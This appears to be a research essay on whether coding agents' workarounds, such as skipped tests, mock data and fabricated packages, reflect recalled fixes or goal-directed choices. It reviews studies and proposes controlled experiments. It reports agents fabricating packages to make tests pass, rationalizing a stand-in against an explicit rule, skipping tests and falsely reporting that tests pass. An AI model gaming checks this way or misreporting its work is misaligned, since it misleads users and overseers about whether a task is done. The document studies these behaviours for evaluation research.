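The purpose an agent seems to show in a workaround could belong to the developers whose fixes it learned from. One of them may have added `pytest.importorskip("pandas")` so that colleagues without pandas could still run the rest of the tests. An agent could reproduce that line without sharing the goal, just as a person who replays a recorded chess game makes moves that fit the aim of winning without trying to win or even knowing the rules.

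But replaying the moves of an earlier game stops working once the opponent plays differently. A model in training has to predict what developers do next in a huge number of different projects, and keeping track of what a developer is trying to achieve should help it predict. If training produces this ability, the model represents the developer's goal in some form. Representing a goal is different from having it, just as a detective can work out a burglar's next move without wanting to steal anything.

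Reinforcement learning weakens the objection further, because it rewards results regardless of what the original author intended. A programmer might skip a test to spare colleagues an irrelevant failure, while an agent can come to skip tests often because doing so removed failures from the test run. The agent's behaviour would then be shaped by a score that played no part in the programmer's decision. The objection that an agent only copies human purposes therefore fits a model trained only on text better than one trained on results. Even so, training on a score can strengthen a habit without making the score the agent's goal.

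Whether an agent has a goal depends on whether it would change its behaviour if a workaround stopped serving that goal, not on where the goal came from. People hold many goals they picked up from others.

### When recall explains everything

Recall can easily become an explanation that no evidence could refute. Someone could say that an agent that uses a standard fix recalled the fix, that one that combines two fixes recalled the habit of combining them, and that one that produces something new recalled the pieces.

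Such flexibility lowers the probability that recall can give to any one move, because the probabilities of an agent's possible next moves must add up to one. If recall allows a hundred different moves equally, each gets only 0.01, and a goal that gives the actual move a probability of 0.30 has a likelihood ratio of 30 in its favour. The evidence therefore favours any rival that makes a specific, correct prediction over a vague version of recall.

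A useful version of the recall explanation predicts particular failures. An agent that recalls how to replace pandas should often misread this file's dates, and it should retry after errors that retrying can't fix. It should also treat a missing program as a lack of permission if the two errors often appear together, as may have happened in the run that ended with a shared directory in the wrong place. Goal-directed agents also fail, but their failures should come from false beliefs or missing skills, and they should fail less often once someone corrects the belief.

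An observer who picks the goal after reading the trajectory can just as easily find one that fits almost any run. Only correct predictions made in advance should count as evidence for either explanation.

### Three questions about goals

People who argue about whether coding agents have goals often confuse three questions: whether the agent has any goal, which goal it has, and whether the goal lasts beyond the task.

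*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the first by comparing what a model can do with what it does. It defines goal-directedness as the model's willingness to use its abilities for a goal, and measures those abilities separately on subtasks, so that a model scores badly for holding back but not for lacking skill. Suppose the agent in the invented example could explain, when asked, that a package that doesn't support this version of Python needs a different one. If the agent never tried another version during the run, it would score low for the goal of a working script.

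*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that behavioural tests judge an agent's actions against a candidate goal, often by comparing them with the best possible actions. In practice, this means nobody can test whether an agent is pursuing a goal without first guessing what the goal is. A low score for the guessed goal doesn't rule out that the agent is pursuing a different one.

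Workarounds are most informative about which goal an agent has, because they often serve one goal and sacrifice another. In one comparison, Matter asked some agents to set up a repository so that its tests pass, and others to set it up and report whether its tests pass. Agents given the second request could have fulfilled it by reporting a failure. Yet under each wording, all 24 runs on the impossible repositories ended in a fabricated package. If the agents had a goal, it was apparently closer to passing tests than to the literal request. They may also have been following a routine for setup jobs, which usually end with passing tests however the user phrases the request.

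An agent's own explanation of the workaround doesn't resolve this. One of Matter's agents mentioned an explicit rule against stand-ins, then called its fake package "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". This reads like a person rationalizing, and may be a sign that the agent had a goal strong enough to make it bend the rule. It may equally be text that made the next command follow smoothly. Matter warns that the logs record what agents wrote before acting, which isn't necessarily why they acted.

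The five workarounds provide almost no evidence of whether an agent's goal outlasts the task. If they serve a goal, a user's request could have supplied it minutes earlier, and the run ends when the agent sends its last message. A lasting goal would have to show up again under a different request, for instance if an agent asked to write documentation looked for more tests to skip.

A consistent style across tasks is not enough to show that an agent has a goal. A person may put on the left shoe first every morning for decades without any purpose in doing so. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, profiled 111 agent configurations using eight measures of how each one searched, edited and tested. They could match a configuration's profile on one half of the projects to its profile on the other half 85.1% of the time, compared with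 0.9% by guessing, though differences in the tasks may have helped. They warn that readers could mistake such profiles for evidence about an agent's reasoning.

### The model and the scaffold

It is also unclear what the goal would belong to, because a coding agent consists of a model and a scaffold. Many older studies can't separate the effects of the two. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) gives the example of a comparison in which one scaffold ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another ran DeepSeek-V3, so either the scaffold or the model could have caused any difference in results.

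*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, April 2026) analysed a larger, better-matched dataset of 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, built from 14 models and eight scaffolds. Apart from a few gaps, every agent had attempted the same 500 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Some models appeared in several scaffolds and some scaffolds ran several models, so the researchers could hold one fixed and vary the other. For each pair of agents, they counted the tasks on which both succeeded or both failed.

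| Pairs of agents | Tasks with the same outcome |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two scaffolds | 71% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet in three scaffolds | 85% to 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds | 93% |
| Different models in SWE-agent | 47% to 85% |
| Different models in OpenHands | 66% to 88% |

Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that both results and behaviour depend mainly on the model. They add that the scaffold matters less as models improve, since the gap in success rates between scaffolds shrank from 19.4 percentage points to 3.8 and then 0.9 over three generations of Claude.

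The model clearly matters a great deal, but both comparisons exaggerate the contrast. Two agents can't agree often if one solves far more tasks than the other. In SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 66.6% of the tasks and Claude 3 Opus 15.1%, so they could have agreed on at most 48.5%, however similar their habits. The shrinking gap depends on the choice of scaffolds. The 3.8 points separate OpenHands from SWE-agent, but a third scaffold, EPAM-AI, solved 76.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet, 10.2 points more than SWE-agent. The 0.9 points come from another pair, Sonar and OpenHands.

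In the same study, Claude 3 Opus began editing at once and Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands first spent nine or ten steps looking around, whatever the size of the bug. Mehtiyev and Assunção infer that agents apply a fixed strategy and don't adapt it to the task. That would be evidence of habit, but they measured size by the number of lines in the official fix, which no agent can see when it starts. A goal-directed agent might well start every unfamiliar task in the same way.

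None of these measurements concerns workarounds. Two agents could fail the same task in different ways, one by skipping a test and the other by running out of steps in an honest attempt. The study also ran each agent only once on each task, so some of the disagreement is due to chance.

Badertdinov and Golubev studied 143,209 agent trajectories and found that the scaffold had a large effect on how agents work. Claude Opus 4.7 used the scaffold's own editing tool for 37.0% of its edits in a plain scaffold modelled on SWE-agent, and for 92.4% in Claude Code. The effort setting also mattered. Between the lowest and highest settings tested, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 31 actions per run to 54, and the share of runs in which it inspected its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. Whether an agent checks its work at the end can therefore depend on a setting the user chose.

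The two studies are compatible. Which bugs an agent can solve seems to depend mostly on the model, but how it solves them depends heavily on the tools and settings around it. James's criterion is about varying means, so it depends on the part of the agent's behavior that the scaffold influences most.

Matter's results bear more directly on the question because the paper counts how often the same model uses a workaround under different conditions. In the simple setup agent, Qwen3.5-Plus had stopped fabricating packages when it was given a rule against stand-ins and a way to end the run by reporting the problem. Matter added both measures to two existing agents, Repo2Run and SetupX.

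| Setup, with Qwen3.5-Plus throughout | Fabricated in Repo2Run | Fabricated in SetupX |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Rule and report added in the scaffold's own command format | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| The same, with every action offered as a tool call | 13 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| The same, with a simpler prompt and no reminder | 0 of 16 | Not tested |

These are small samples from two repositories and one model, but a change from 16 to 0 is hard to attribute to chance. The reminder in the last row, which Repo2Run normally sends after every step, tells the agent to get the tests to pass. An agent that receives this message forty times in a run will look persistent, and at least some of that persistence may come from the scaffold's text. Matter removed the reminder and replaced the prompt at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

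### A reading of the five steps

In the invented example, the reinstall doesn't change the odds that the agent was pursuing a goal rather than recalling a common fix. Replacing the library is slight evidence of a goal, because the agent moved on once further reinstalls had become pointless. The mistake with the dates is what we would expect from recall, but many people in a hurry would make it too.

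The mock is the strangest of the five workarounds. The second library had installed by then, so the import worked, and the remaining fault was in the dates. A few made-up rows could neither correct the dates nor produce the known totals, so they brought the agent no closer to a working script or a passing test. The agent had used a remedy for a missing package after the package problem was solved. This is the best evidence in the run for recall, but it isn't strong, because a confused agent with a goal might have done the same.

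The agent then restored the original import, which undid its only real progress. If it had still been trying to get the script working, it would have done better to keep the second library and correct the dates. The new setting for the test runner could not have removed the error either. These two consecutive steps served no plausible goal, which suggests that the agent was working through things people do about import errors.

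When the agent skips the test, its behaviour again fits a goal, but that goal is now a test run without failures. The invented ratio of 1.2 seems about right here. The skip is better evidence of which goal the agent had, if it had one, than of whether it had any.

Training can also explain the false report that the tests pass, though it looks like the most deliberate act of all. A model trained only on runs that passed their tests, like those that Lauffer and colleagues kept, could easily learn to end by reporting that the tests pass, whatever the summary in its prompt shows.

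## Experiments that separate a recalled fix from a goal-directed choice

A single trajectory usually fits both a recalled fix and a goal-directed choice. To distinguish them, an experimenter can change the situation so that skipping the test no longer helps the agent reach the goal, then run the agent again and see whether it still skips the test.

### Telling agents to write tests, or not to

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, changed the prompt to try to alter one behaviour, writing new test files while fixing a bug. This isn't a workaround, but it looks just as purposeful. They first studied six leading models from late 2025 on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, all in the same plain scaffold, whose prompt recommends testing edge cases and leaves the rest to the model.

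GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the 500 bugs, though it wrote a new test file for only 12 of them. Claude Opus 4.5, the top model, solved 74.4% and wrote test files for 83.6%. The researchers then told two models to write at least one new test file, told two others to write none, and ran all four on the same bugs again.

| Model | Instruction | Bugs with a new test file | Bugs solved | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
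| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 2.4%, then 95.6% | 359, then 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 62.0%, then 97.8% | 371, then 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 97.6%, then 30.2% | 317, then 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 88.4%, then 14.6% | 300, then 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in bugs solved is statistically significant, though Kimi's true loss could be as large as 6.4 percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved 27 bugs it had failed to solve before, and failed to solve 27 it had solved before. Chance could explain much of this change, since each bug was run only once per prompt.

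The test files apparently did little for the result, as one would expect of a routine, but this doesn't settle why the agents wrote them. A driver who checks the mirror on an empty road gains nothing that day but still does it to avoid a crash. The agents could also check their work without a new test file, by running the project's own tests or a one-line command. Many of the files served mainly for exploration. On the bugs it solved, Claude Opus 4.5's test files had on average 20 lines that printed a value and only five that checked one.

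Kimi's results are better evidence of habit. The prompt told it not to write new test files or scripts, but it still wrote test files for 151 bugs (30.2%). It may have chosen to break the rule when a test seemed useful enough, but a strong habit would produce much the same behavior.

### Food that a rat no longer wants

An experimenter can make a reward less desirable, which is the standard animal test of habit, or stop the action from bringing it.

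*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) describes an experiment in which hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind whether they pressed or not. The researchers then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. In a test where the lever delivered nothing, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. Both groups had acquired aversions of similar strength, so the treatment alone can't explain the difference. These rats had been pressing to get the food, so their behaviour was goal-directed.

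A more recent rat study found signs of habit instead. *Stimulus control of habits* reports that rats given lithium chloride, which makes them ill, came to eat far fewer sugar pellets. In a test without pellets, they still pressed as much as untreated rats, which looked like habit. When pressing delivered pellets again, they pressed less than the untreated rats, so they also seemed to respond to results.

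A coding agent sees the output of every command, so it is normally in the same position as the rats that got pellets. The first action that changes a file or the environment is therefore the most informative, because the agent has not yet seen whether any fix works.

People can keep acting for a worthless result for reasons other than habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes an experiment in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes that had become worthless. The patients also knew less than healthy participants about which response earned which outcome. Five attempts by other researchers to create habits in healthy people through very long practice all failed. An agent that repeats a useless fix may likewise not know that the fix is useless, so experimenters have to test the agent's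 knowledge separately.

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment for AI agents but have not run it. Researchers would train two identical copies of an agent by rewarding certain responses, one copy briefly and the other for much longer. They would then make the reward worthless and test both copies without feedback. If long practice creates habits, only the copy trained longer should keep responding.

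### Five designs

Five experiments could help distinguish a fix that a coding agent recalls from one it chooses to reach a goal. Two closely resemble the rat studies, and two others require changing or comparing the model's training.

| Design | If the agent recalls the fix | If the agent chooses it for an end |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle with no published fix | It tries familiar commands that can't work | It finds a route from the documentation |
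| A familiar error whose usual fix can't help | It starts with the usual fix anyway | It starts with something else |
| The same error under a changed request | It does the same as before | It drops the fix once nobody needs the result |
| Training with and without examples of a fix | Without examples, nothing replaces the fix | Another method with the same effect replaces it |
| A base model and its later-trained version | Both use the fix whether or not it helps | The later version uses it mostly where it helps |

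#### An obstacle with no published fix

Experimenters could write a package manager with invented commands and errors and a short manual. Suppose every package has a colour, and a machine accepts only certain colours until the user changes a setting. No forum answer explains this rule, so an agent that changes the setting must have used the manual. An agent that types the usual Python install command, writes a mock and then skips the test is more likely to be trying familiar workarounds in turn.

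An agent could still succeed with an invented installer by following a general routine it has learned, reading the manual, because the installer resembles real ones. Failure is also ambiguous, because the agent may want the package but be unable to work out the installer's rule. The test works only while the installer stays private, since a later model may train on any published version.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues tested how much language models rely on memory by giving them familiar tasks with changed rules, such as a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. The models did worse than under the normal rules. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) reports that models could often name the faulty file from a bug report alone, without seeing the project, and did so more often for projects in the benchmark than for others. Both papers show that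 memory raises scores on programming tasks. The invented installer would test what an agent does when it can't rely on memory, which neither paper shows.

#### A familiar error whose usual fix can't help

Here the agent gets an ordinary import error and a note that no version of the package supports this version of Python. Reinstalling the package therefore can't fix the error, and the agent has this information before it acts. The setup changes what reinstalling achieves without changing the user's request.

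A reinstall takes only a few seconds, so a goal-directed agent might try one in case the note is wrong. Limiting the number of commands would discourage this. An agent might also pass the test through more detailed recall, if it has learned that this particular note rules out a reinstall. Testing with an invented installer that has the same problem would help exclude this possibility.

The nearest published result comes from a task much simpler than coding. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the model GPT-OSS-20B moved one square at a time across a grid towards a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. They suggest the model had learned in training to associate keys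 with progress, as in many games.

Some of those pickups may have been accidental, since the model collected the key by entering its square. But 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key, which is hard to explain as accident. The model seems to have mostly pursued the goal while being somewhat influenced by an old association, so neither "habit" nor "goal-directed" alone would describe its behavior accurately.

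#### The same error under a changed request

One experiment keeps the files and the error the same, but the user no longer wants what the fix would achieve. This is the closest equivalent to making a rat dislike its food. For example, the user could write, "I'm deleting this script today. Tell me why the import fails." The request shouldn't forbid the reinstall, because a ban would test obedience instead.

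Matter compared two requests, and every run ended in a fabricated package. This looks like habit, but the comparison only partly separates a recalled fix from a goal-directed choice. Both requests mentioned passing tests, so the value of a pass to the agent may not have changed much between them.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* includes a cruder devaluation test, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse at building a tower of blocks when told "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". This result would fit either an agent that works less when the result loses its value or a model that continues text in a likely way, since people who hear that their work is pointless often do it badly.

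To check for this second possibility, Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking models from other companies to predict the result from the text alone. If the predictions are right, the experiment can't distinguish an inner state from a likely continuation. They tried this check on a study that had described GPT-4 as anxious after it read about traumatic events. Three such models correctly predicted how much GPT-4's anxiety score would rise and how much it would fall after a relaxation text.

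Checking whether an agent learned its behavior from text matters less for workarounds, because an agent that drops a fix when the fix stops helping is making a goal-directed choice either way. Someone claiming that the agent wants things as a person does would need this stricter check.

#### Training with and without examples of a fix

Researchers with an open corpus could train two copies of a model and remove every example of `pytest.importorskip` from the training data of one. That copy would seldom write the call, whether the model normally uses it from recall or to reach a goal, because an agent can't choose a method it doesn't know. Researchers would learn more from what that copy does instead when a test fails because of a missing module. If it comments out or deletes the test, the model was probably working towards a clean report and found another way to get one. If it just stops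 at the error, the other copy's skips were probably recall.

Training a large model twice is very expensive, so it is more realistic to use a small model or repeat only a late stage of training. Near-copies of the line could also remain in the training data after the line is removed, and a model could assemble it from related examples.

Without any further training, researchers could add what Schulz and Scheuber call a "told copy", a model that reads about something in its prompt instead of training on it. Here it would be the copy trained without the examples, with the documentation for the skip in its prompt. If both the told copy and the copy trained on the examples skip only where it helps, knowing about the fix is enough to explain the behaviour. If only the copy trained on the examples also skips where it doesn't help, the examples have created a habit. The researchers would first have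 to check that the told copy can use such documentation on another task. By training a habit into a model on purpose, they could also measure how often recall alone produces a skip, which is one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio.

#### A base model and its later-trained version

One experiment compares a post-trained model with its base model, which has only been through pretraining. Many base models can't manage a whole run in a scaffold, so the fairest comparison gives both versions the same trajectory up to the first error and samples the next command many times. If the base model already favours the same fixes, they probably came from the pretraining corpus. The experimenters then repeat the comparison with a note that the usual fix won't work, to see which version takes the note into account.

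Later training changes a model's skill and obedience as well as any goals it has, so a difference between the versions could have several causes. Schulz and Scheuber describe a control from their earlier work that used pairs of identical small models. In each pair, both models took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on its actions. That model learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs.

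Two similar coding agents could receive the same number of rewards, with only one agent's rewards depending on passing tests. If only that agent began to skip tests, the link between tests and reward would be the cause. The skipping could still be a habit that reward had strengthened, so the experiment would also need a case where skipping doesn't help.

#### What nobody seems to have tried

Matter's experiments partly cover two of the designs. The withheld secret key was an obstacle without a published solution, and the two requests were a mild change of goal. Nobody appears to have tried the other three designs on coding agents' workarounds. The training studies by Muennighoff, Singhal and their colleagues compared models trained with and without certain data, but they measured how many tasks the models solved. Research on how agents recover from broken tools may also contain relevant results,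 though researchers would have had no reason to describe them as tests of habit.

### Ability and belief

A fair test has to allow for missing skills and false beliefs. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* allows for skill with this score:

```
(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)
```

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers first asked it only to estimate a block's height, which showed how accurate it could be, and then simulated the tower it would build with that accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that random choices give a 15 cm tower, full use of the model's ability gives 18 cm, and its actual tower is 17 cm. The model scores 2/3 because it gained 2 of the 3 cm it could have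 gained over random choices.

The models date from early 2025 or before, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower.

In a test of persistence, a tower of 15 blocks fell partway through, and the researchers recorded whether the model rebuilt it. They were less confident in another test, which counted how often a model measured one block, because models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action. They acknowledge that this count doesn't separate habitual from deliberate behaviour, and counting an agent's reinstalls has the same problem.

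False beliefs are harder to detect from outside. Project Telos, which aims to detect goals in AI systems, combines behavioural tests with attempts to read the model's internal state. The behavioural tests start with a simple grid, then rotate or reflect it, disrupt the model's route, and finally introduce competing goals. A model that had only memorised a route would go to the wrong square after a rotation. In the published experiments, rotating, reflecting or otherwise rearranging the grids made no significant difference to GPT-OSS-20B's performance. However, the grids were random, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them.

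The researchers also trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a model's internal activity. The probe reconstructed a rough map of the grid, including where the model seemed to place itself and the goal. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on this map. Many of the model's errors may thus have come from a mistaken idea of where things were rather than from a wrong goal.

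This evidence is suggestive at best, because a probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model acts on it. The real grid explained the model's moves better overall than the reconstructed map (87% of moves were right on the grid and 82.5% on the map). The researchers think the map may have done worse because the probe had to pick a single square for the model and another for the goal. When they edited the internal activity directly, the model's choices changed only if they edited every layer at once.

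A similar probe could still help with the run in which an agent read "sudo: not found" as a lack of permission and moved to another folder. If the agent's internal activity resembled that of runs with a real permission error, a false belief would better explain the move. If the activity instead represented the program as missing, the move would look more like habit.

### Whether anyone can measure a goal

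*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that any measurement of goal-directedness depends on how the researcher describes the goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The researcher can always add another detail to the goal, and the mouse's behaviour so far will fit both versions. On this view, a score describes how well a chosen model fits the mouse's behaviour, not an objective property of the animal.

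The argument limits what the five designs can establish, but it doesn't undermine them. An experimenter can count how often an agent reinstalls a package when that helps and when it doesn't, without deciding what the agent ultimately wants. Identifying the goal is harder. If an agent stops skipping tests once skips count as failures, it might want a clean report, a satisfied user or a quick end to the job. Further conditions can distinguish between some of these goals, but never between all possible ones.

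In one of the paper's examples, a mouse that wants cheese can't do better than one that wanders about, because the maze has no cheese. Likewise, if no action could lead to a working script, an agent's actions can't show whether it wants one. A good experiment should therefore always leave the agent an honest way to succeed.

The paper's case against probes is weaker. It describes an experiment in which up to 1,000 small networks were each trained on one of two tasks, and attempts to identify the task from a network's raw weights did no better than chance. But the probes for GPT-OSS-20B read one model's activity while it worked, which is much easier because the same information doesn't have to look alike across a thousand networks. The paper makes a fair point that a goal may be stored differently in each system, so a probe trained on one coding model may be useless on the next.

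The paper also accepts that measures of goal-directedness can be useful. It recommends watching how agents behave in realistic simulations as the constraints change. The experiments that vary the error or the request do much the same on a small scale.

### A full experiment on the sales script

The following experiment combines the invented installer, the useless fix and the changed request. The agent gets the sales script, its single test, a failed import and a page of notes about the machine. In every condition, it can produce the right totals honestly by rewriting the script with Python's built-in tools, if it reads the dates correctly.

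| Condition | What the notes or request say |
|---|---|
| Baseline | pandas is available for this version of Python; the user wants correct totals and a passing test |
| No version | The same request, but no version of pandas supports this Python |
| Script unwanted | pandas is available, but the user is deleting the script and only asks why the import failed |
| Skips count as failures | As in "No version", but the project treats a skipped test as a failed one |
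| Invented, available | The script needs a private package, and its colour is one that the machine accepts |
| Invented, unavailable | The same package has a colour that the machine can never accept |

The last two conditions use the invented package manager, and the agent has to combine the manual with the notes to see whether an install can work. Both use the same request as the baseline.

Two hundred runs per condition would be enough to detect large effects. Each condition should use 20 versions of the script, with different data and date formats, and run each version ten times. That makes 1,200 runs for one model. The difference between two conditions would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, or somewhat more because runs of the same script will resemble each other. Chen and colleagues spent about $1,600 on 2,000 runs with new prompts, so at the same rate the experiment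 would cost just under $1,000.

Before the main runs, the experimenters would give fresh copies of the model the same notes and ask whether installing the package could work. They would drop any version of the script for which more than one answer in ten was wrong, because an agent that misunderstood the notes would otherwise look like one acting from habit.

A program can record the first command that changes anything and whether that command is an attempt to install the package. At the end of each run, the finished script is tested on a hidden sales file with ambiguous dates such as 03/04/2025, which a script that relies on a mock or a skipped test can't handle. People who don't know which condition the run was in then judge whether the agent's final message is true.

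Suppose the agent starts with an install in 80% of baseline runs.

| Result | Better explanation |
|---|---|
| Still about 80% in "No version" and "Script unwanted" | Recalled fix |
| About 5% in both | Goal-directed choice |
| About 40% in both | A mixture of the two |
| About 5% in "No version", but 80% in both invented conditions | A learned rule about familiar messages |
| About 5% in "No version" and in "Invented, unavailable", and 80% in "Invented, available" | Goal-directed choice, with recall of a familiar rule much less likely |

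In "Script unwanted", an agent may install the package just to confirm its diagnosis, so a moderate installation rate wouldn't prove much. The experimenters could check whether the agent removes the package afterwards or mentions the test in its answer.

The skipped tests need a separate comparison. Suppose 30% of runs in "No version" end with the test skipped. If the skip rate stays at 30% when skips count as failures, the agent is probably recalling a standard fix. If it falls to 3%, the agent was skipping tests to get a clean report. The experimenters could then use the hidden sales file to see what it did instead. An agent that wanted correct totals would have to rewrite the script properly, while one that wanted only a pass might change the expected values in the test. If hardly any runs in "No version" end with a skip, the comparison can't distinguish the explanations, and the experimenters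 would need a harder script.
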